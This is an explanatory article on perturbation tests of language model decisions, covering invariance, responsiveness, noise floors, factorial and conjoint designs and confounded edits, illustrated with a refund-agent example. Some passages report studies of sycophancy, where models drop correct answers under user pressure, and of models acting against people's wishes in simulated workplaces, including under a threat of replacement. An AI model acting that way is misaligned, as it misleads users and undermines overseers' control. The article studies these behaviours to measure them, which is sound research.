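# Perturbation tests of language model decisions: which inputs drive the choice

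## What a perturbation test is and where it comes from

A perturbation test is an experiment to learn which parts of a language model's input drive its decisions, and whether those parts should. A language model is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that produces text in reply to text. The experimenter makes one change, called a perturbation, to the text the model receives, has the model respond many times to both versions, and compares its decisions. The test doesn't require access to the model's internal workings, so outsiders can use it on commercial systems.

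Suppose an online shop uses a language model to decide refunds under the rule "refund if returned within 30 days of delivery". A customer who returned a kettle 12 days after delivery politely asks for a refund, and the model approves it. An experimenter then edits the record to say the kettle came back after 41 days, and changes nothing else. This is a decisive change, because under the rule the model should now refuse. In another version, the kettle still came back after 12 days, but the customer is rude. This is a cosmetic change, because the rule doesn't mention manners, so the model should still approve the refund. Responsiveness is how reliably the decision changes in the right direction after a decisive change, and invariance is how reliably it stays the same after a cosmetic one.

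The prompt is everything the model reads before it responds, which here means the rule, the order record and the customer's message. The refund model is also an agent, meaning that it can act by using tools, for instance to look up an order or issue a payment. Days since delivery is a state variable, a fact about the situation that can vary and on which the right action may depend. Real shops have more state variables. The retail agent in *τ-bench* (2024), a simulated customer-service test, must match each user to an account, refuse requests about other people's orders and get an explicit "yes" before it changes anything, so the right action there also depends on identity and consent.

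The same prompt can yield different decisions. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and draws one of them, which is called sampling. A run is one complete response or task attempt, sampled afresh, and a single draw can make two runs diverge. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters. At zero the program always takes the most probable token, so every run should be identical, but often they differ. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes 1,000 runs of one open model at temperature zero on the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman", which produced 80 different texts. The first 102 tokens were the same in every run, after which 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". The runs differed because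 computers round when they add, so the order of the additions affects the last digits of the result, and that order varied with how many other requests the server was handling. When the engineers kept the order constant, all 1,000 texts matched.

Agents inherit this variability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task, including customer-service requests for refunds and cancellations, and found that agents able to solve a task often failed it on another attempt. Comparing one run before an edit with one run after it therefore shows very little about the edit's effect. If the refund agent approves a request in 7 runs out of 10, two runs on the unchanged prompt will give different decisions 42 percent of the time.

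*The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) states the ideal in terms of probabilities to allow for chance. Let *x* be the facts that matter under the rules and *n* the surrounding story. Given both, the model assigns a probability to each decision, written M(*x*, *n*). A stable model satisfies M(*x*, *n*₀) = M(*x*, *n*₁) for any two stories, though single runs may differ. The probabilities should also shift towards the new answer when new facts reverse the correct decision.

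### Four kinds of decision-maker

A model can do well or badly on each requirement separately, which gives four outcomes.

| | High responsiveness | Low responsiveness |
|---|---|---|
| **High invariance** | Sound: approves at day 12 and refuses at day 41, whatever the tone | Rigid: gives everyone the same answer |
| **Low invariance** | Easily swayed: applies the deadline to polite customers but gives in to rude ones | Wrong on both: decides by tone and disregards the date |

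A test of invariance alone cannot distinguish an agent that decides well from one that always gives the same answer. An agent that refuses every refund would get a perfect score, because rudeness, spelling and the customer's name never change its decision. Measuring accuracy may not reveal the problem either. If 90 percent of returns arrive in time, an agent that approves every refund is right 90 percent of the time.

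*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that invariance and responsiveness place no limit on each other. The paper compares an agent that always gives the same answer to a thermometer welded to a fixed reading. That agent scores 1 for invariance and 0 for responsiveness, while an agent that reverses its answer after any edit scores 0 and 1. Averaging the two scores doesn't distinguish these agents, because both average one half, as does an agent that tosses a coin. Chen and colleagues therefore report the two scores side by side.

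They also measured the gap between invariance and responsiveness in seven language models that judged whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Some edits changed only the style of the claim. Others widened it or made it more certain, for example by deleting a hedge, and human annotators decided which edits altered the correct verdict. The judges kept their verdict after 94.5 percent of the stylistic edits and changed it after only 31.9 percent of the edits that should have changed it. Part of this gap comes from the threshold the researchers chose to turn the judges' graded scores into verdicts, because a threshold that protects invariance lowers responsiveness somewhat. Even so, a study that tested only stylistic edits would have missed how often the judges failed to respond to edits that mattered.

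The same gap limits what *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026) can show. Kilov and colleagues gave eight models 1,000 short moral cases, then added unrelated stories, irrelevant details or old chat logs, and asked each time for the morally relevant features. The number of features listed often changed, but their content stayed much the same. A model that recited one stock list of moral concerns for every case would do just as well on this measure. The paper's optimistic conclusion therefore depends on earlier comparisons with human answers, which Kilov and colleagues use to show that models handle the unaltered cases properly.

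### Relevant by what standard

Whether an edit is decisive or cosmetic depends on what the model is supposed to judge, so an experimenter has to name a standard before applying either label. If the shop's model had the job of choosing which messages a human manager should read, rudeness might be decisive and the delivery date irrelevant. Chen and colleagues observe that an edit to a text's register is cosmetic when the question is whether a claim is well supported, but decisive when the question is tone. The size of an edit doesn't determine its label, since changing "some" to "all" can change which verdict is correct, while rewriting a whole paragraph can leave the correct verdict the same.

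A written rule is the firmest basis for judging whether an edit should change a decision. *HOLogicBench* (2026) gave each of 250 cases in law and finance one edit that changes the correct answer and a control edit that preserves it, and used formal checks to confirm which edit was which. It also recorded whether the model answered each version correctly, which catches a mistake that counting changed decisions would miss. For example, a refund agent that refuses at day 12 and approves at day 41 has changed its decision, but in the wrong direction.

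When no rule determines the right choice, researchers often use expert judgment as the standard. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) varied the patient's gender and the writing style in medical cases, then compared models' treatment choices with those of human experts. The experts' choices changed less. Expert judgment is a less definite standard than a refund deadline, because experts disagree and a patient's sex is relevant to some diagnoses.

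Whether a change in the prompt should affect the answer can also depend on the user's goal. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) kept the data and the question fixed and varied only whether the request was neutral or pressed the model to "show that prices increased". This pressure should not affect the number if the user wants an honest estimate. The same words are an instruction if the user has openly asked for one side of a debate, though even then the data have not changed.

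Good decisions about gambles and investments can turn out badly, so theories of rational choice offer a standard for judging them. Under subjective expected utility, a decision-maker weights the value of each possible outcome by how likely it seems and picks the option with the highest total. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) estimates how strongly a model's choices follow differences in expected utility, which makes agreement with the theory a matter of degree. By this standard, a change in the odds should change the choice when it makes a different option best.

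An experimenter can also edit the standard the model applies. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested models that screen content for safety, giving them a strict policy and then a lenient one. Between 32 and 71 percent of verdicts flipped, nearly all from unsafe to safe, as they should. Moving the exceptions within the policy without changing its meaning produced a flip effect of 6 to 9 percent. The paper concludes that the models cannot distinguish the two kinds of change. That seems too strong, since changing the meaning had several times the effect, but 6 to 9 percent is still a lot for a change in order alone.

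### How the method developed

The idea behind perturbation tests is older than language models. Linguists have long used minimal pairs, words such as "pat" and "bat" that differ by one sound and mean different things, to show which differences in sound can change a word's meaning in a language. Software engineers use metamorphic tests, which check whether a program's output changes or stays the same as expected when its input changes in a known way. Engineers can run these tests without knowing the correct output for either input, as long as they know how the two outputs should be related.

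Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) named the method in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*. They studied two programs that score online comments, one for toxicity from 0 to 1 and one for sentiment from −1 to +1. They took 1,000 real comments from each of four sources, replaced a pronoun in each comment with the names of controversial people, and measured how much the scores changed.

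Here *f*(*x*) is the score of the original comment and *f*(*x*ₙ) is its score with the name *n* put in. Score sensitivity is calculated for a single name, as the average of *f*(*x*ₙ) − *f*(*x*) over all the comments, so a positive value means that the name tends to raise the score. The other two measures are calculated for a set of names. Score deviation is the standard deviation of a comment's scores across the names, averaged over all the comments. Score range is the gap between a comment's highest and lowest scores, averaged in the same way. For the sentence "I hate" followed by a singer's name, the toxicity program gave 0.90 for Justin Timberlake, 0.80 for Katy Perry, 0.74 for Taylor Swift and 0.69 for Rihanna. The range for that sentence is 0.21 and the standard deviation is about 0.08.

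Across the real comments, the average range was a little over 0.10 for toxicity and between 0.36 and 0.42 for sentiment. Ordinary names would probably give smaller ranges, because the researchers deliberately picked controversial people. The effect on labels matters more to moderators. Changing the name could switch the label of roughly 10 to 40 percent of the comments marked toxic, depending on the score threshold for toxicity. Prabhakaran and colleagues also saw that a name can change what a sentence means, so "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" should get very different scores. An edit can therefore change more than the experimenter intended, a problem that later researchers had to take much more seriously.

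These earlier tests all measured invariance. In 2020 two groups added tests in which the answer should change. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a toolkit that borrows from metamorphic testing. Its invariance tests make an edit that should not change the output, such as replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a message to an airline. Its directional expectation tests make an edit with a known effect, such as adding "You are lame." Google's commercial sentiment program failed the location test in 20.8 percent of cases. When an insult was added, its score became clearly more positive in 34.6 percent of cases.

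Some of the directional tests were weaker than they look. The insult test requires only that the score not rise, so a program that gave everything the same score would pass. CheckList's tests on pairs of questions were stricter. Two models had to judge whether two questions were duplicates. When the testers changed a person's name in both questions, the verdict should have stayed the same, but the models failed 12 and 9 percent of the time. When the testers changed the name in only one question, the models should have judged that the questions were no longer duplicates, but they failed 35 and 30 percent of the time.

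Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, built test sets from the second kind of edit. Experts made small changes to questions from ten existing datasets, usually so that the correct answer changed. For example, they changed "two dogs" in a picture's description to "three dogs". Models' accuracy fell on all ten datasets, in the worst case from 79.9 to 54.2 on a reading test. They also measured contrast consistency, which gives credit only if the model gets the original and every edited version right, and it was 39.0 percent on the same reading test. People tested on four of the datasets lost between 0.4 and 6.8 points, so the edits had not simply made the questions harder. Success on such a test set proves less than failure does, because no set of edits covers every case near the original.

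Researchers had already found a more startling form of this failure in image recognition. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built a network that can run backwards. They combined the part of its output that determines the label for one picture with the rest of its output for a second picture, then computed the image that matched the combination. The image looked to a person like the second picture, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities as the first across all 1,000 categories. They called this insensitivity excessive invariance. Until then, most of the field had worried about oversensitivity, in which invisible changes to an image flip its label.

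Making a model less sensitive to irrelevant changes may also make it less responsive to relevant ones. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) found that classifiers trained to resist small changes were more likely than classifiers without that training to miss changes that altered the true label. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) found the same trade-off and made models fail with edits that people responded to but the models provably did not. These results concern image classifiers, and language models may behave differently, but they are still a reason to measure responsiveness again after any training meant to make a model steadier.

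With large language models, researchers returned to oversensitivity. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the layout of prompts, meaning capital letters, spacing and the punctuation after a label. They tried ten layouts on each of 53 tasks and measured the gap in accuracy between the best and worst layouts. The median gap was 7.5 percentage points, and on one task with LLaMA-2-13B it reached 76. Changing the layout could also change which of two models scored higher, so they asked researchers to report a range of scores over many layouts instead of a single score.

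*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) uses small open models to partly explain why rewording a prompt changes a model's output. To a first approximation, the resulting change in the log probability of the next token is at most the steepness of the output's response to the model's internal state, multiplied by the distance between the internal states that the two wordings produce. The language models moved equivalent prompts further apart from layer to layer, whereas an image classifier moves similar inputs closer together. When Liu and Chu forced the distance to zero at one layer, the sensitivity dropped.

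Researchers disagree about how much of the problem remains. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, blame much of it on rigid scoring, which marks a right answer wrong when the phrasing is unexpected or reads the answer off the model's token probabilities. Sclar and colleagues had scored their models in these ways, so their largest figures may reflect the scoring as much as the models. But *Brittlebench* (2026) still found that typing errors alone lowered the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on a standard exam by about 2 percent, and Rabanser and colleagues found that agents coped well with broken tools but often had trouble with reworded instructions. Now that models issue refunds and advise doctors, researchers have shifted their attention from exam scores to how an edit changes a model's decisions.

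## Measuring how much an input counts

The simplest design is a single paired edit. Suppose the refund agent approves a plainly worded request in 96 of 100 runs when the kettle came back after 12 days, and in 10 of 100 when the experimenter changes 12 days to 45. If *p*₀ is the approval rate before the edit and *p*₁ the rate after it, the difference in decision rates is

*D* = *p*₁ − *p*₀ = 0.10 − 0.96 = −0.86,

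a fall of 86 percentage points. Both rates are estimates, and another 100 runs would give slightly different ones. The standard error measures how much the difference would typically vary if the experimenter repeated the whole test. With *n* independent runs of each version it is √[*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n* + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*], which here comes to 3.6 points. Going about two standard errors either side of the estimate gives a 95 percent confidence interval, in this case a fall of between 79 and 93 points.

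A single paired edit measures only the effect of that edit in that prompt. The agent might be more lenient about late returns of shoes than of kettles, or when a late customer writes politely, and this comparison would not show it.

### Flip rates and the noise floor

Many studies report a flip rate instead. The experimenter pairs each run on the original prompt with a run on the edited one and calculates

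*F* = (pairs with different decisions) / (all pairs).

A flip rate is easy to misread because two runs on the same prompt can also disagree. If the agent approves with probability *p*, the chance that the first run approves and the second refuses is *p*(1 − *p*), and the reverse is equally likely. Two runs on an unchanged input therefore disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is called the noise floor. It is zero for an agent that always makes the same choice and reaches 50 percent for one that approves half the time.

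Suppose that polite wording raises the approval rate for late returns from 10 to 22 percent. The expected flip rate between the plain and polite versions is 0.10 × 0.78 + 0.90 × 0.22, or 27.6 percent, but most of this is noise. Two runs on the plain version disagree 18 percent of the time, and two runs on the polite version disagree 34.3 percent of the time. These two noise floors average 26.2 percent, so the edit adds only 1.4 points. In general, the flip rate minus the average noise floor equals (*p*₁ − *p*₀)², where *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the approval rates before and after the edit, so a modest effect in a single prompt barely raises the flip rate.

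Flip rates are more useful across many prompts. If an edit raises approval by 20 points in half the cases and lowers it by 20 in the other half, the average difference is zero, but the flip rate exceeds the noise floor by 4 points.

Noise floors can be high. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5-mini descriptions of 1,000 real people from a European survey and had it answer 15 attitude questions three times as each person. The answers differed in 29.5 percent of pairs of identical requests. They used that figure as the baseline for judging how many answers changed when they removed information from the descriptions.

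The noise floor also depends on the system that runs the model. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) reran security tests of four agents on a server that handled requests in batches. Between 1.4 and 6.3 percent of the verdicts changed even when the seed, the number that determines the random draws, stayed the same, and 6.7 to 15.1 percent changed with a new seed. In one control, two copies of a system with identical settings disagreed on 116 of 397 verdicts, apparently because one had compiled its program from scratch and the other had loaded it from a cache. Experimenters should therefore measure the noise floor on the same system and in the same way as they measure the effect of the edit.

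Some researchers try to reduce the noise by comparing the most common answer before and after an edit, as *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) does. With few runs, the most common answer is still noisy. If the refund agent approves 60 percent of the time, two batches of five runs on the same prompt will have different majorities 43 percent of the time. This comparison can also miss a real change, since approvals can fall from 95 to 55 percent without changing the majority.

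### Changing one factor at a time

An experimenter who suspects several influences usually starts from one prompt, changes a single factor, restores it and moves on to the next. This takes few runs, and any change beyond the noise is easy to attribute, but it covers very few of the possible situations. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017), a review of how scientists test mathematical models, represents the possible combinations of factors as a cube. If the test starts at the centre and moves each factor alone, it can reach the faces of the cube but never the corners, where several factors are extreme together. With ten factors, all the points tested lie within a sphere that fills 0.25% of the space. The review calls the method perfunctory unless the model is known to be linear, meaning that each factor has the same effect whatever the others are.

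Changing one factor at a time can miss a cause when another is enough to produce the same decision. Suppose the shop refuses returns that are late or damaged, and the test starts from a kettle that is both. Repairing the kettle doesn't change the decision, because the return is still late. Moving the return date inside the deadline doesn't change it either, because the kettle is still damaged. An experimenter would conclude that neither factor matters, though each is enough for a refusal. They would have to change both at once to see an effect.

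Language models substitute one cue for another. Suchecki and Florès ranked the items in a person's description by how well they predicted GPT-5-mini's answer to each question. When they withheld only the strongest item, the second-ranked one became the strongest predictor on 13 of the 15 questions. Withholding the top three together removed about half of the variation in answers that the description had explained. If a model's decision stays the same when one fact is removed, the model may still have been using that fact and switched to another.

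### Testing every combination

A full factorial design tests every combination of the factors. For the refund agent, two delivery dates and two tones make four versions of the prompt. The table gives the number of approvals in 100 runs of each.

| | Plain | Polite | Effect of politeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **12 days** | 96 | 92 | −4 |
| **45 days** | 10 | 22 | +12 |
| **Effect of lateness** | −86 | −70 | |

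On average, lateness lowers approvals by 78 points and politeness raises them by 4. Each average uses all 400 runs, and its standard error is half the square root of the sum of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* over the four cells, or 3.1 points. The interval for lateness is a fall of 72 to 84 points. The interval for politeness runs from −2 to +10, so a researcher who looked only at the average might conclude that the agent ignores tone.

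That average of 4 combines a loss of 4 points for punctual customers with a gain of 12 for late ones. When the effect of one factor depends on another, the two factors interact. We measure the interaction as the difference between the two effects, 12 − (−4) = 16 points, with a standard error of 6.1 and an interval from 4 to 28. The gain for late customers has an interval from 2 to 22 points, which is evidence that being polite gets some customers refunds that the rule forbids. The loss for punctual customers could easily be chance, since its interval runs from −11 to +3.

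The test of the interaction has to be on the difference between the two effects. It isn't enough to find that one effect is statistically significant and the other isn't, because the two can still be almost the same size.

Researchers can also express effects as odds ratios. The odds of approval are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the odds ratio compares the odds after an edit with the odds before it:

OR = [*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁)] / [*p*₀/(1 − *p*₀)].

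Politeness multiplies the odds of approval by 2.5 for late returns and by 0.48 for punctual ones. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, prefer odds ratios because a rise from 1 to 5 percent is a much larger relative change than a rise from 50 to 54 percent, although both are four points. The odds ratios are 5.2 and 1.2. A shop counting wrongful refunds will still want percentage points to estimate how many to expect. The choice of scale also affects whether an interaction appears, because an edit that doubles the odds everywhere adds about one point to a rate of 1 percent and 17 points to a rate of 33 percent. In the refund example, politeness has opposite effects on late and punctual returns, so the interaction appears on either scale.

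Full factorial designs quickly become large. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) explains that *k* factors with *L* values each need *L*ᵏ versions, so twelve factors with two values each need 4,096. A fractional design tests a selected subset of those versions. Researchers can still estimate the average effects and some of the interactions, but they have to assume that many of the possible interactions are small. *TCARD* (2026), for example, gives a method for screening the components of a prompt while limiting how many are present at once, and tries it on a language model with only 21 evaluation runs allowed.

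### Randomising many attributes at once

Political scientists face the same problem when they study how voters weigh a candidate's party, age, sex and education. Their usual solution is a conjoint experiment, which shows each person two profiles with randomly drawn attributes, has them choose one, and repeats this many times. A language model can take the place of the voter. There are usually too many combinations to estimate the effect of each, as *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) notes, so researchers estimate the average marginal component effect, or AMCE. This is the average change in the chance of being chosen when one attribute changes and the others vary at random. Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, write it as

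AMCE = E[*Ȳ*(*ℓ*, *A*) − *Ȳ*(*ℓ*₀, *A*)].

Here *ℓ*₀ and *ℓ* are two values of the attribute, such as "plain" and "polite", and *A* stands for all the other attributes. *Ȳ* is the average chance that a profile with those attributes is chosen, and E is the average over the values of *A* that the experimenter's random draws produce. If the draws are independent, and neither earlier choices nor the order of the profiles matters, the AMCE can be calculated as the share of polite profiles that the model chose minus the share of plain profiles that it chose.

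An AMCE depends on the mix of cases in the experiment. Applying the same definition to approvals in the refund table, where half of the returns are late, gives politeness an AMCE of +4 points. With the same agent, it would be 0.9 × (−4) + 0.1 × 12 = −2.4 points if only a tenth of the returns were late, and +10.4 points if nine tenths were. Researchers who want an AMCE to describe real use should draw the attributes in realistic proportions. They can look for interactions by calculating it separately for, say, late and punctual returns.

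Listing attributes side by side may also change how much they count. Fu and Li (2025), in *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment*, argue that people pay unusual attention to the few attributes a survey shows them, which exaggerates their effects. They add that the prominence of one attribute can change the weight of another, and so reverse an effect or change which attribute matters most. Their experiments on people supported these predictions. It is unclear whether language models behave the same way, but a short list makes each fact more prominent than it would be in a long email thread.

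With outcomes other than a choice between profiles, researchers can randomise the factors in the same way and fit a logistic regression. Järviniemi and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, varied 12 features of simulated workplaces to learn what makes models act against people's wishes. They modelled the odds of such an act as

log[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = *b* + *c*₁(*F*₁) + … + *c*₁₂(*F*₁₂),

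where *F*₁ to *F*₁₂ are the features, *b* sets the starting rate and each *c* gives the contribution of one feature. Raising *e* to the difference between two values of *c* gives the odds ratio for that change. The formula adds the contributions and has no terms for interactions, so a feature that matters only in combination with another appears as a weaker effect of its own.

### Decisions near 0 or 100 percent

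If a model already approves 99 percent of requests, a customer's politeness can raise the approval rate by at most one percentage point. This ceiling effect, like the floor effect near zero, can make a model look invariant when its inclination has moved. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes the problem using a lead and a push. The lead is how far the model's original answer is ahead of the alternative, and an edit flips the answer only if its push toward the alternative is at least as large. A model that flips less often may have started with a larger lead, so the paper compares models' reactions only on questions where the lead was similar.

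Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of its own judgment. They had models judge short moral cases, then replayed each conversation with and without a line in which the user gave the opposite opinion. They measured the line's effect as how often the model changed its answer with the line minus how often it did so without it. Across ten models, a fairly confident opinion had an effect about 40 percentage points larger on cases where the model's first answers were divided than on cases where all 21 agreed. For Anthropic's Sonnet 5, the effect averaged 25.5 points overall and 91.7 points on the ten cases where it was most divided.

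Even 21 identical answers don't prove that a model is certain. A model that gives the other answer 13 percent of the time will still produce 21 identical answers in a row about one time in twenty. A model that gives the other answer 3 percent of the time will produce 100 in a row about as often. Setting the temperature to zero makes the problem worse. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, point out that a model that abandons a correct answer in 20 percent of random draws will then appear never to abandon it. They took 20 random draws for each question instead.

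The best protection is to include cases where the model could decide either way, such as a return with an ambiguous delivery date. The test also needs a positive control, a decisive change that shows the model can change its decision at all. *The Paradox of Robustness* tested whether emotional stories sway models that apply written rules. It also changed the facts that determined the right decision, and the models then decided correctly in 82.2 percent of runs. A fixed habit of approving or refusing therefore could not explain why the stories did not sway them.

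### Supporting a claim of no effect

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that an edit has no effect. The average effect of politeness on the refund agent could be zero, or it could be 10 points. Reporting the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest true effect that a test has an 80 percent chance of finding, helps readers judge what the test could miss. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates it as 2.8 standard errors, or 8.6 points in the refund example. A test this small would often miss an effect of 5 points.

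An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter. The researcher sets a margin in advance, say 3 points either way, and tests separately whether the effect is above −3 and whether it is below +3. Both tests pass at the 5 percent level exactly when the 90 percent confidence interval lies inside the margin. For politeness that interval runs from −1 to +9, so the refund agent fails the equivalence test. If tone made no difference for punctual customers, the researcher would need about 1,100 runs of each version for an 80 percent chance of passing.

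The margin should reflect what matters in practice. *Design-Driven Inference for Online Experiments* (2026), which compared prompts for mathematical proofs, set it at about half a point on the scoring scale, the smallest difference a manager would care about. Researchers without a natural margin can report the narrowest one their data support. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does this because it has more than 11,000 paired trials, enough to make even a trivial effect statistically significant. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* calls such figures exclusion bounds, since they rule out larger effects but can't establish equivalence unless a negligible effect was defined in advance.

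A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. *The Paradox of Robustness* uses both methods. Emotional stories changed approval rates by −0.1 points, with an interval from −1.7 to +1.4, well inside the paper's margin of 3 points. The Bayes factor was 18.7, so the data were 18.7 times as probable if the stories had no effect as if they had one. This number depends on how large the effect is assumed to be, and the paper based its assumption on studies of people. Varying the assumed size gave Bayes factors from 6.2 to 62.5. The result is strong evidence that the stories affect models much less than they affect people, and weaker evidence against a very small effect.

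### Clustered runs and repeated tests

A thousand runs on one request are weak evidence about refunds in general. Runs on the same scenario resemble each other, so they carry less information than runs on different ones. If each scenario has *m* runs and the correlation between them is *ρ*, the variance of the overall average is 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* times what it would be with independent runs. With 20 scenarios, 50 runs of each and a correlation of 0.2, the thousand runs give as much information as about 93 independent ones. A simple way to account for this is to calculate the effect of the edit within each scenario and base the standard error on how much the 20 effects vary. Researchers group choices by respondent in conjoint experiments for the same reason.

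More runs can't make up for having few scenarios. *The Paradox of Robustness* has thousands of responses but only nine basic scenarios. It estimates that 0 percent of the variation in results between scenarios was real, but the interval extends to about 65 percent.

Testing many edits also produces false alarms. If 20 edits have no effect and the researcher tests each at the 5 percent level, the chance that at least one appears significant is 64 percent when the tests are independent. The Holm correction reduces this risk by ranking the *p*-values and setting a stricter threshold for the smallest ones. The result can then depend on which tests the researcher counts. Gupta and colleagues found that moving an instruction about answer format made one small model give in to a user's objections more often and another less often. The difference between the models had a *p*-value of 0.0059, which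 was significant after correction when they counted only their six main tests but not when they counted all 41 comparisons. They reported both results and explained why they preferred the shorter list, but a list fixed before the experiment would be more convincing.

Choosing a scenario because of its results creates a further bias. Järviniemi and colleagues saw almost no misbehaviour in their first scenarios and had to revise them until some appeared. They warn that if a researcher adjusts a scenario involving a threat of replacement until the model misbehaves, and then removes the threat, misbehaviour is likely to decline somewhat even if the threat had no influence. The researcher selected that exact scenario for its high rate of misbehaviour, so almost any change will bring the rate back towards normal. To limit this bias, Järviniemi and colleagues tried out their revisions on randomly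 chosen models and combinations of factors, and registered their main questions in advance. Stopping an experiment as soon as the result looks significant has a similar effect, and Molitor and colleagues provide intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks.

### Specific sensitivity or general instability

A model that reverses its decision after a decisive change may be responding to the new fact, or it may be a model that reverses its decisions after almost any change. One solution is to subtract unnecessary changes from correct ones. Jia (2026), in *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, defines the score as

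*B* = P(correct new decision | decisive change) − P(departure from the correct decision | irrelevant change).

For the refund agent, moving the date from 12 to 45 days produces a correct refusal 90 percent of the time, and adding politeness to the punctual request produces a wrong refusal 8 percent of the time, so *B* = 0.90 − 0.08 = 0.82. Agents that always approve or always refuse score zero. The score should still be reported with its noise floor, because the agent wrongly refused 4 percent of punctual requests without the added politeness. The score also depends on which irrelevant changes the test includes. When an equal number of polite late requests is added, the error rate rises to 15 percent and the score falls to 0.75.

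A stricter approach compares the edit of interest with a matched random edit, one of the same size and kind but with no special importance. For the change from 12 to 45 days, a suitable match would be a change to another two-digit number in the order record, such as the number of kettles in stock. If both edits flip the decision equally often, the agent is reacting to altered numbers in general.

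Roy and Saifuddin (2026), in *Surface Cues Over Structure*, used this approach to test whether language models can diagnose attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from brain scans. Their data came from 768 people, 280 of whom had ADHD. For each person, they worked out which of 116 brain regions were active together and listed the 20 best-connected regions, called hubs. They replaced 5 or 10 hubs with less connected regions. In the clinical version, the replacements involved brain networks that research has linked to ADHD. In the random version, the researchers chose the replacements at random. If a model's diagnoses reflected the clinical evidence, the two versions should have affected them differently.

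Some of the six models reacted strongly to the edits, and Alibaba's Qwen3 changed up to 74 percent of its diagnoses. That rate alone does not show close attention to the hubs, because the effects of the clinical edits did not consistently differ from those of the random ones. Across the models, three prompt formats and two sizes of edit, only 5 of 36 comparisons between clinical and random edits showed a significant difference, and about two would be expected by chance. Replacing ten hubs did not reliably flip more diagnoses than replacing five. In *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026), by contrast, stronger edits to ordinary quiz questions generally produced more flips.

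The 36 comparisons used McNemar's test, which counts only the cases where one version gave the right diagnosis and the other a wrong one. It calculates how likely these cases would be to split this unevenly if each version were equally likely to be the right one. The test can therefore miss an edit that changes many diagnoses but corrects about as many as it spoils. It also treats each single run as fixed, as *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) points out, so it doesn't measure how much a second run would differ. This matters for the two of the six models that sampled their answers at random.

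One model in the study, Qwen2.5, only looks invariant. It changed at most 14 percent of its diagnoses when the hubs changed. But in another part of the study, with one format of the scan data, it declared everyone healthy. It was therefore right about the 63 percent of people who were healthy, but it missed every case of ADHD.

A single random edit may be unusually harmless or disruptive, so it is better to use several. *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (2026) switched off selected internal parts of models that judge cognitive impairment from speech and compared each selection with 20 matched random ones. If a selection were no different from the random ones, it would have the largest effect of all 21 only about 5 percent of the time.

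## When an edit does not test what it is meant to test

A perturbation test can mislead if the edit changes more than the experimenter intended, even with plenty of runs, a measured noise floor and a matched random edit. Suppose the edit has the customer return the kettle after 45 days instead of 12. The return is now past the deadline, but the customer has also had an extra month to use the kettle, and may have sent it back only because it broke. If approvals fall, the agent may have applied the deadline, or it may have inferred that the kettle was worn. An edit is confounded when it changes something besides the intended variable, or leads the model to infer such a change. More runs don't help, because they all use the same flawed edit.

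Better-chosen dates can separate the two explanations. Going from 29 to 31 days crosses the deadline but adds little likely wear to the kettle, while going from 31 to 60 days adds a month of possible use without crossing the deadline. An agent that applies the rule should change its decision between 29 and 31 days but not between 31 and 60. If approvals fall from 70 percent at 29 days to 66 percent at 31 and 20 percent at 60, the agent is reacting to lateness in general.

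### What the model fills in

*The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2025) studies confounded edits in simulated shopping, where a language model answers as a customer would. With real customers, a researcher can show them a randomly chosen price without changing anything else about their lives. A simulated customer has only the facts in the prompt, and the model has to fill in the rest. If the prompt gives a high price for a soft drink, the model may answer as if rival drinks are expensive too, because prices in real shops tend to rise together. The edit would then change more than the soft drink's price, so it would not test the effect of that price alone.

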